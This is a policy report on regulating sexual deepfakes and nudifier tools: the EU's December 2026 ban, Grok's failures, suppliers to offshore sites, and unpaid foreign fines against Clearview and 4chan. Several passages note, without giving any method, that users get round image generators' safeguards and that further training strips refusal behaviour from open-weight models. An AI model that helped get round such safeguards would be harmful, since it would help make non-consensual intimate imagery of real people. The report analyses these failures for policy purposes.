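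In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women and an American politician still available on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links Wired had identified. This shows that old images remained online, but not necessarily that Grok was still making them. However, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In September Ofcom warned the whole industry that it had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

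### Lawsuits at home

The newest cases are within the United States. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Victims are also suing, including three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers had used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual material. Skai.gr's *Αγωγές κατά της SpaceX για το Grok* (2026) notes that 35 attorneys general have also taken up the matter, and that the two states' complaints focus on Grok's "spicy mode", a setting for sexual content.

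These plaintiffs are better placed than the French judges because the defendant and its assets are in the United States, and because Section 230 gives less protection to a company whose own model made the images. In a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

xAI still blames users. It says they deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, which it says it tightened promptly. In July it sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Some users clearly acted with criminal intent, and prosecutors should pursue them. But the safeguards also failed when reporters openly mentioned the lack of consent, so getting round them did not take much effort. xAI also reports suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects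 such tips in the United States. The centre has said that more than 90 percent of xAI's reports lacked the information needed to act on them.

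## Nudifier websites and the EU ban of December 2026

Most nudifiers, the AI tools that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, are small websites whose owners hide, unlike Grok, which belongs to a large company with assets in many countries. A customer who uploads a photo and gives an email address gets the first few pictures free. After that the sites charge monthly subscriptions or sell coins, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, and a growing number also make short explicit videos from a single photo. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole business was worth up to $36 million a year.

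The European Union has banned nudifier tools since 2 December 2026. The Grok scandal built momentum for the ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Legislators included the ban in the amending regulation that also gave providers more time to start marking their output. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June, and Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026) called the result a win from an attempt at deregulation.

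### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act bans outright. The first covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The second covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit.

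Providers may not offer a system in the Union if its purpose is to make such material, as a nudifier's is. The ban also covers a general image generator if it makes such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

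The regulation's preamble treats the safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts for nude pictures of people, but users can get around the blocks. Such a failure would not automatically make the product illegal, but a company that learned of it and did nothing would face legal trouble.

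A service that makes nude images of consenting people can remain legal. Under the preamble, the service should be able to reliably collect the depicted person's consent and prove it afterwards. A box that the uploader ticks can hardly meet that standard, since it records only what the uploader claims.

The ban does not cover cartoons, medical images, virtual fitting rooms or pictures that do not show intimate parts. It therefore excludes realistic fakes of women in bikinis, which Grok made in large numbers in January. Most private users also fall outside it, because the ban on using a system to make this material, like the disclosure duty, applies only to professionals. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is still subject to criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

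The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The ban clearly covers dedicated nudifiers, so guidance matters mainly to companies with general image models, which must judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate.

### Who enforces it, and against what sum

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, the highest in the Act, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies, as with the marking duty. If one small company earned all of the $36 million that Indicator estimated for the industry, its fine could not exceed about $2.5 million. For a website with a few employees, an order to leave the market is a greater threat than the fine.

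National authorities and the Commission's AI Office divide enforcement as they do for Article 50. A typical nudifier runs on somebody else's model, so the member states are responsible for it, and they are unevenly prepared. Germany gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, which has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Ireland's AI Office is five months old. Austria had not named an authority when the ban began, as the Austrian Grüne (2026) complained.

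The Commission's online complaint tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, so a woman in Vienna could not use it against an ordinary nudifier. She could go to court, where the Commission says people can enforce the ban directly. This gives her more than the Act's marking and disclosure duties do, but she would still have to find the operator.

If an operator abroad does not respond, an authority may be able to have access to its website restricted as a last resort under EU product surveillance law. This requires a serious risk. A nudifier probably poses one, since the preamble to the ban says these systems pose "a severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights.

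### The audit on the first day

Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most visited nudifier websites on the morning the ban took effect. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten still opened in Germany and Italy. The traffic analysis firm Similarweb estimated that the ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. These figures count visits, not people or images.

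To avoid undressing a real person without consent, the researchers uploaded a photorealistic picture of an invented one. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six (five in the Greens' summary of the audit) showed a nude result for free. Nine of the sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

The test does not strictly prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. A site could in theory accept generated faces and refuse real ones, though that is hard to believe of services that sell the undressing of uploaded photos. Indicator argues that regulators will need either full insight into how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photos donated by volunteers. The preamble allows authorised testing, but only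 in connection with the ban on child sexual abuse material.

The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), appeared to be offline. It was the only one with an evident legal base in the EU, which fits the view that a law works best on people within reach of its courts. But this is a single site, and nobody has shown that the ban closed it or that it will not return under another name.

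Only about a sixth of the visits came from the EU, so a site could block European visitors and keep most of its business. It would then comply with the ban, but Europeans could still reach it through a virtual private network, and anyone outside the EU could make pictures of European women as easily as before.

One day is too early to judge a ban, and the Greens who called for immediate enforcement were its main champions. But the longer trend is not encouraging. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The two lists of sites may differ, so the industry has not necessarily grown almost fourfold in a year, but there is no sign that it has shrunk.

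### Earlier cases against the operators

Authorities and victims outside the EU had pursued the operators of nudifier sites for more than two years before the ban. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people behind 16 of the most visited sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The companies he named were registered in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia. One of them, Briver, settled in June 2025, paying $100,000 and accepting a permanent ban on running such sites. By then ten of the 16 sites were offline or no longer available in California.

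A site that is unavailable only in California still operates elsewhere. Chiu got further than most because some of the defendants were American companies, and because an operator loses little by blocking one state.

In November 2025, Ofcom fined another of Chiu's defendants, the British company Itai Tech, £50,000 for running a nudifier without proper age checks and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. Ofcom had to use the rules that keep children away from pornography, and a nudifier that checked its customers' ages would have complied with them. The government has since moved to ban the tools themselves. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reported that ministers also plan guidance on having internet providers block sites that the Online Safety Act cannot reach and that refuse to comply.

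Australia has pursued both an operator and a user. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company whose nudifiers had been used on Australian schoolchildren that it risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. The company withdrew the services from Australia in November 2025, but this did not protect people in other countries.

The user was Anthony Rotondo, who had posted fakes of well-known Australian women on MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes. While he was in the Philippines, he told eSafety that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He later travelled to Australia, where police arrested him, and in September 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay A$343,500. His case illustrates Goldsmith's point about enforcement. The Australian rule applied to him all along, but Australia could enforce it only once he was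 in the country.

Clothoff, the hardest case, became notorious in September 2023, when boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used it to make fake nudes of more than 20 girls from local schools. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey, helped by a law clinic at Yale, sued its operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Her lawyers believe that a brother and sister in Belarus run the company, and delivering the court papers proved difficult. Also in October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Apple and Google had removed Clothoff from their app stores, but in January 2026 people could still use it on the web and through Telegram.

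The operators of MrDeepFakes shut it down in May 2025, though no court had ordered them to, and it has not come back. They wrote in a notice on the site that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data loss made it impossible to continue. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a few days earlier, and journalists were about to name a Canadian pharmacist as a central figure behind the site. It is impossible to say which of these pressures mattered most.

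*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined other forums after the new law and the closure. It found that sharing of sexual deepfakes did not fall overall and that activity spilled over onto other platforms. The study treats the law and the closure as a single shock, so it cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show what would have happened if several large sites had closed at once.

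### Seized domains and what stays in search results

American authorities have started to seize web domains. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that carried fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September prosecutors in Manhattan seized twelve more, whose sites depicted about 1,200 real people. They had not yet charged anyone, according to Wannenmacher's *Deepfake-Pornos* (2026).

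American officials can seize a .com address even when the site's operator is abroad and unknown. Every domain ending has a registry, a company that keeps the master list of addresses, and the registry for .com is in Virginia. With a court order, officials can make the registry redirect an address to a government notice. But the operator still has the files and can publish them under a new name, perhaps with an ending whose registry is in a less cooperative country.

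Search results also remain after the sites close. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched in late September for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women in public life. They used Google's custom search tool and did not download or store any such images. The search turned up 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament.

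That figure includes everyone "depicted in or associated with" such material, but only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. The researchers found gateway pages for 22 members. These pages put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier but contain no fakes. For many others, the researchers found only search results without the content behind them. Some of these results may never have led to a fake, since sites misuse politicians' names to attract visitors.

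The results for 26 members came from domains that authorities had already seized. One of these, CFAKE, had been seized nearly four months earlier, but Google still returned its pages for ten members. The links no longer work, but voters who search for a politician may still see her name beside the title of a pornographic page.

### The companies that serve the sites

A nudifier depends on ordinary businesses, including a domain registrar, a web host, a payment firm, and a search engine or advertiser that brings in customers. Most of these are large companies with offices and assets in Europe. A regulator that cannot find the operator can therefore put pressure on the operator's suppliers, the strategy Goldsmith and Wu described in 2006.

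According to the Greens' summary of the December audit, all ten sites used Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and protects them from attacks. Eight let customers log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Indicator also found advertisements on Meta's platforms for the company behind one of the sites. A year earlier, Indicator had found that five of ten leading sites used Cloudflare and six offered a Google login.

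Sites that publish finished deepfakes have much the same suppliers as nudifier sites. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports that Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites with sexual deepfakes made without consent, 38 of which existed only for that purpose. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider, Google led in security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail led in email. However, Cloudflare's service sits between the visitor and the server and hides the server's address, so another company may store the files.

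The Commission acted indirectly on the first day, using the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. The act's extra duties for the largest services do not cover payment firms, domain registrars or companies like Cloudflare.

Shultz and colleagues want to close that gap. They propose that:

- app stores, payment providers, hosts and registrars should have to check whom they serve
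- search engines should drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it
- the nudifier ban should also cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models
- regulators should act on their own initiative instead of waiting for victims to complain

For the first of these, they suggest the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, and a "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. Britain's Bribery Act, for instance, makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. A payment firm would similarly be liable for a nudifier's income unless it had made a serious effort to screen out such customers.

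The brief also faults EU law for setting no fixed deadline for removals, whereas platforms in the United States and Britain now have 48 hours. A deadline would help with the larger platforms but do little about the small offshore sites where, according to the brief, most of the harm occurs.

### Does the pressure work?

MrDeepFakes is the best evidence that it can, if its closing notice was truthful. The app stores are a second, disputed example. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) searched Apple's and Google's stores for apps made specifically to create nudes, found none, and concluded that the stores' ban apparently worked. A few weeks later Indicator wrote that nudifying tools often did have apps in both stores. Both could be right if the apps present themselves as something else, such as a photo editor. Benjamin Shultz, a co-author of both the audit and the Agora study, has observed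 that apps and advertisements reappear after companies remove them.

Meta's record is similar. It blocks searches for words like "nudify" and is suing one provider over its advertisements, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, but Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms during 2025. Offlimits also found that Google led straight to pages that compare and promote nudifier sites.

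Pressure therefore seems to work better when a supplier is hard to replace. An advertiser can open a new account in minutes, but a site that loses its data, or its only way of taking card payments, may not recover. A site without card payments can accept cryptocurrency, but this would put off many casual customers, especially teenagers.

The main objection is that payment firms and hosts would decide what is legal, with no judge and usually no appeal. They have little to gain from keeping a doubtful customer, so they tend to drop lawful ones as well. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including some legal ones, after pressure from payment companies. Hosts and registrars also usually can't remove a single picture without switching off the whole site.

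These are good reasons to be careful with general platforms, which host unlawful pictures among lawful ones. They are much weaker for a site whose only business is undressing people in uploaded photos, which a payment firm can confirm by looking at the site for a few minutes. A public list of sites that an authority has found in breach would answer most of the objection, because companies would then be carrying out a decision that the operator could challenge in court.

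A more serious worry is that the ban could shift the trade to other countries. The IWF's *CSA partners from around the world join forces*, a joint appeal by child protection groups, argues that the tools will keep harming children everywhere as long as they are legal and accessible anywhere. It calls on governments to ban them within two years.

### Open-weight models

Even a perfect ban on services would leave the underlying technology available. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. At least two of the ten audited sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. An operator can copy such a model to a new server in an afternoon. A user with a good graphics card can run it without a website, which leaves no payment to stop or domain to seize.

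Developers can train a model to refuse, but people with the weights can undo that by training it further on pornographic pictures. The regulation partly accounts for this. It requires safeguards to hold against misuse that needs no significant technical modification, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the system. Köver explains that someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system as if they had developed it.

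This seems a fair way to divide the blame. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, had warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, arguing that this would stifle research and strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market. The drawback is that responsibility passes from an identifiable company to someone who may be hard to identify or locate.

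Models pass from the developer to the anonymous modifier through distribution sites, which are easier for regulators to reach. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company with an office in Paris. It stores models for download and hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics reported finding "virtually no safeguards" there against uploading or running tools for sexual deepfakes, although the company's rules prohibit such images. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited moderated their output, according to The Next Web. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, said that most of the Spaces tested could make non-consensual intimate images and that people were using them to do so.

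Few of these Spaces need to be designed as nudifiers, since a general image editor without a filter can produce the same images. But such an editor falls under the ban's rule on foreseeable misuse if its provider offers it in the Union. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the person who built the Space counts as the provider, and the answer may differ between Spaces.

Pressure on a distributor can get models removed from one site without keeping them off others. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from its payment companies. Within weeks, users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, using copies that other people had kept.

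Running a model at home still takes some skill and an expensive computer, whereas a nudifier site requires only a photo and an email address. The boys in Almendralejo used a ready-made service. A ban that removed such services from search results, app stores and card payments would put the tools out of easy reach of most schoolchildren, though it would not stop a determined abuser with technical knowledge.

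## Clearview AI and 4chan: penalties against companies abroad

Regulators often cannot find out who runs a nudifier site, but they know who runs Clearview AI and 4chan, two American companies that have refused to pay foreign fines. Although neither is in the business of making synthetic likenesses, their cases show what can happen after a regulator identifies a foreign company and rules against it.

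### The decisions against Clearview

Clearview's software collects photos of faces from public web pages and converts each face into measurements that a computer can compare. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, the company claims to have more than 60 billion photos. Regulators in six European countries have ruled against the company under data protection law.

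| Country | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine, 2022 | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice, May 2022 | Under appeal |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million fine, October 2022, and €5.2 million in April 2023 for not complying | Unpaid |
| Austria | Orders to erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, May 2023 | Ignored, according to noyb |
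| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, announced September 2024, and up to €5.1 million for not complying | Unpaid |

Clearview's fines and penalties in EU countries total roughly €100 million. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company has paid none of them and appealed only in Britain. Each country had to act separately because the EU lets one regulator take the lead, as Ireland's does with X, only when a company has a base in the Union.

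The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's privacy regulators cooperate, reports in *Facial recognition* that Clearview had two months to prove to the French regulator that it had stopped collecting photos of people in France without a legal basis and had deleted those it held. It sent nothing. The Dutch regulator also faulted the company for having no representative in the Union, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Austria had ordered it in 2023 to appoint one. Unlike the AI Act's marking duty, data protection law requires a representative, but the requirement did not make Clearview cooperate.

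Clearview's defence is that European law does not apply to it. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) quotes the company's argument that it has no place of business or customers in the EU. Clearview made a similar argument about France in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). It never put this argument to a Dutch court, because it did not object to the regulator's decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

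The company behaved differently at home, where it could not ignore the courts. In June 2024 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois that combined privacy claims from around the United States. Lawyers estimated that the deal could be worth more than $50 million. Clearview admitted no liability.

A fine can go unpaid even when the company is within reach. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that Ireland's data protection regulator had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. Irish courts have to confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and companies can contest it first. Google and Meta have large businesses in Ireland, so the state can expect to collect whatever is upheld on appeal. Clearview has no appeal pending in any EU country and still has not paid.

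### The British ruling on reach

The UK kept the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, in its own law after Brexit. The regulation covers a company with no base in the UK if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. In 2023 a first tribunal accepted that Clearview met this condition, but cancelled the fine because it considered the work of the company's clients, foreign police and security agencies, to be outside the regulation.

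The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company does not benefit merely because its customers carry out state functions. It also read "monitoring" broadly. Automated collection and sorting of data can count if somebody may later use the data to profile a person, even if no human is watching. A company is also covered if its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

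Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview presumably cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain.

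Clearview also argues that it falls outside the regulation because it serves foreign governments. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, replied that only states can claim that protection. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, notes that this argument would matter only if the court first found that Clearview did no monitoring of its own.

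The ruling is of limited use against deepfakes, because making a fake of someone does not clearly count as monitoring them. A foreign deepfake service would usually come under the GDPR by meeting its other condition for companies abroad, offering goods or services to people in the country. A nudifier that sells to British customers meets that condition, but one that blocks them arguably does not, even if its foreign customers upload photos of British women.

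More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law. The Upper Tribunal sent that question back to the lower tribunal. Even if the regulator wins on every point, it will still have to collect the fine from a company in the United States.

### 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom

4chan is an anonymous message board. In 2025 Ofcom used its powers under British law to request the company's assessment of the risk from illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan sent neither. Ofcom fined the company £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the company another £520,000, most of it for failing to check the ages of users who could see pornography.

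4chan and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025. Katten's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*, a law firm's account, sets out three main grounds. The companies argued that Ofcom had emailed its demands instead of using the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with evidence. They also argued that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and that Section 230 protected them from liability for what their users post.

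Ofcom did not have to answer most of this. Its motion to dismiss, quoted in MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025), relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from American lawsuits. 4chan invoked the exception for commercial activity, but Judge Rudolph Contreras found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not as a business. He wrote that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and he dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

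Neither company has a physical presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect the money, and 4chan could still raise its constitutional objections there. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes the judge's remark that the company "may find a receptive audience" if the penalties are penal in nature. The remark is not binding, because the judge did not have to decide the point, and Byrne is not neutral, but it is consistent with long-standing American law.

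Ofcom is still demanding the £520,000. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that Byrne had answered the latest demand with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts block recovery, there comes a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

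### Why courts do not collect another country's fines

In 1825 the US Supreme Court wrote that "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In 1892 it explained that whether a foreign law is penal depends on whether it punishes an offence against the public or compensates a private person. On that test, a fine payable to a regulator looks penal, while damages payable to a singer do not. The statutes that most American states use to recognise foreign money judgments also expressly exclude fines and penalties.

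The rule exists partly because punishment is an exercise of government power. A judge who collected a foreign fine would be enforcing a foreign government's policy, possibly one that the judge's own legislature had rejected. The judge would also have to examine whether the foreign procedure was fair, which could cause a diplomatic dispute. British courts follow the same rule, so they would not collect a civil penalty for the FTC. Countries can make exceptions by treaty, and EU members have agreed to collect some of each other's financial penalties, but Europe and the United States have no similar agreement.

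The rule against enforcing foreign penalties protects people from governments whose laws are much worse than Britain's. If American courts collected Ofcom's fines without question, they would struggle to justify refusing to collect a Russian fine for insulting the army. But the rule also lets a company with no assets abroad ignore even a reasonable foreign penalty.

### What a regulator can still do

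Most of Ofcom's unpaid fines have a similar explanation. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes that Dawes told the committee companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still operating unchanged. The blocks give Ofcom part of what it wanted, since a child in Britain can no longer simply open those sites, but they would do much less for someone whose deepfake is still visible in other countries.

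Companies with something to lose in Britain behave differently. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content in a British court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. Some of the others may have ignored Ofcom without saying so, but his figure suggests that open defiance is rare.

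A regulator can also pursue the people who run a company. After Clearview refused to comply, the Dutch regulator began to examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) describes this as a fallback in case the fine could not be collected, as in France and Greece. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. If convicted, Clearview's executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. Anthony Rotondo's arrest in Australia shows that an order can become enforceable when the person it targets travels, but an executive who knows about the case can stay out of Europe.

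A court can also order internet providers to block the site. The providers use much the same techniques as China's filters, but the order names particular sites and comes from a judge. Byrne says 4chan has already accepted the risk of a British block, and expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for power to block sites before an investigation starts rather than after it ends. Blocking would achieve nothing against Clearview, because its harm to Europeans does not depend on their visiting its website.

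Regulators can also warn or fine a foreign company's customers. The Dutch authority announced that Dutch organisations may not use Clearview, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. Dutch police have to take that seriously even if Clearview ignores it. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service. These measures can keep a product out of a country's institutions, but the company can still sell searches of Europeans' faces to clients elsewhere.

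### American resistance

Besides leaving foreign fines uncollected, the US government has threatened to retaliate against governments that impose them. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president told trade officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face restrictions if the EU did not change its approach.

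In May 2025 the State Department also announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considers responsible for censoring speech in the United States. That December it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A few weeks later the center produced the most cited count of Grok's sexualised images.

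Byrne, quoted by Tsai, says that either of two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove sovereign immunity from foreign censors and let Americans sue them in federal court. 4chan lost its case on immunity alone, so these bills would allow the kind of suit that Judge Contreras rejected.

American officials justify these measures with the First Amendment. They argue that a platform facing large foreign fines will adopt the stricter rule everywhere, so Americans will lose speech that their constitution protects. The European Commission condemned the visa bans and defended the EU's right to regulate its own market. EU rules apply to every company that serves people in the Union.

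The American argument is strongest against removal orders with worldwide effect, which EU law does not forbid. It is weaker when a company can comply by blocking users in one country, which Ofcom generally accepts. It hardly applies to sexual fakes, since Congress has made publishing them a crime and given platforms 48 hours to remove them. But the United States does not always distinguish between kinds of content when it resists foreign enforcement. The Justice Department, for example, refused to help French investigators with a case that covers both sexual images of children and complaints about X's algorithm.

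### Criminal cases and evidence abroad

Criminal law can reach individuals, but enforcing it usually requires help from foreign police, who may not regard the conduct as a crime. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared offences involving sexual deepfakes of adults.

| Country | Main conduct covered | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
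| England and Wales | Creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | Magistrates' court only |
| United States (federal) | Publishing, or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing; distributing | 1 year; 2 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made it |
| South Korea | Creating; possessing, buying or watching | 7 years; 3 years |
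| Ireland | Distributing with intent to harm, or recklessly | 7 years |
| Canada | Distributing | 10 years |

Many countries extradite people only when the conduct is a crime in both countries, and some apply the same rule to sharing evidence. Watching a sexual deepfake of a singer is a crime in South Korea but not under US federal law. The EU's directive on violence against women will narrow the differences within the Union, because it gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images without consent a crime.

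Obtaining evidence is often the harder part. A British detective who needs account records from an American company traditionally sends a request through a central authority in Britain to the US Justice Department. If the department accepts it, a prosecutor asks an American judge for an order, and the company's response is sent back through the same channels. In 2013 a review group appointed by the White House estimated that the process took about ten months on average, by which time a platform may have deleted the logs.

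Since 2022 an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British investigators send orders directly to American companies, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The new English offence of creating an intimate image has a much shorter maximum sentence. A company may still hand over basic account details voluntarily.

These obstacles appear to have affected the British investigations into Grok images. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that several investigations had stalled because police could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas. The article is by an outside contributor and draws on the outlet's earlier reporting, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But all three obstacles are to be expected given the legal position.

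On 13 November 2026 the Danish parliament's Justice Committee questioned the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, in an open hearing. *Denmark Questions Platform Liability* (Teige, 2026) reported that members wanted to know how the government could pursue criminal cases, at home and internationally, against companies that distribute sexualised deepfakes of children.

An EU regulation on electronic evidence, due to apply from August 2026, will let prosecutors in one member state order a service provider's representative in another to produce data, normally within ten days. Denmark does not take part because it has an opt-out from EU justice law, so its prosecutors have to rely on older and generally slower forms of cooperation, even when a platform's European office is in Ireland.

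### What the cybercrime treaties add

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Britain, Japan and most EU members, but not China or Russia. Members must be able to preserve data quickly when another member asks, before the formal request arrives, and must staff a contact point around the clock. These procedures cover electronic evidence of any crime, so they can help with a deepfake case. The convention also requires members to criminalise child sexual abuse material, including realistic images, although they can opt out of covering realistic images. It does not require them to criminalise sexual fakes of adults. A protocol from 2022 would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for subscriber details,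 but it needs five ratifications to take effect, and countries were slow to ratify it.

The United Nations adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. About 70 countries, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 or soon after, as did the EU. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. Signing does not bind a country to carry out the treaty, which takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

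The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the first global treaty to require countries to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. But it defines these images as recordings that were "private at the time of the recording", which fits leaked photos much better than deepfakes, since a deepfake doesn't record a real event. Governments could interpret the definition broadly, and they could also go further in their own laws.

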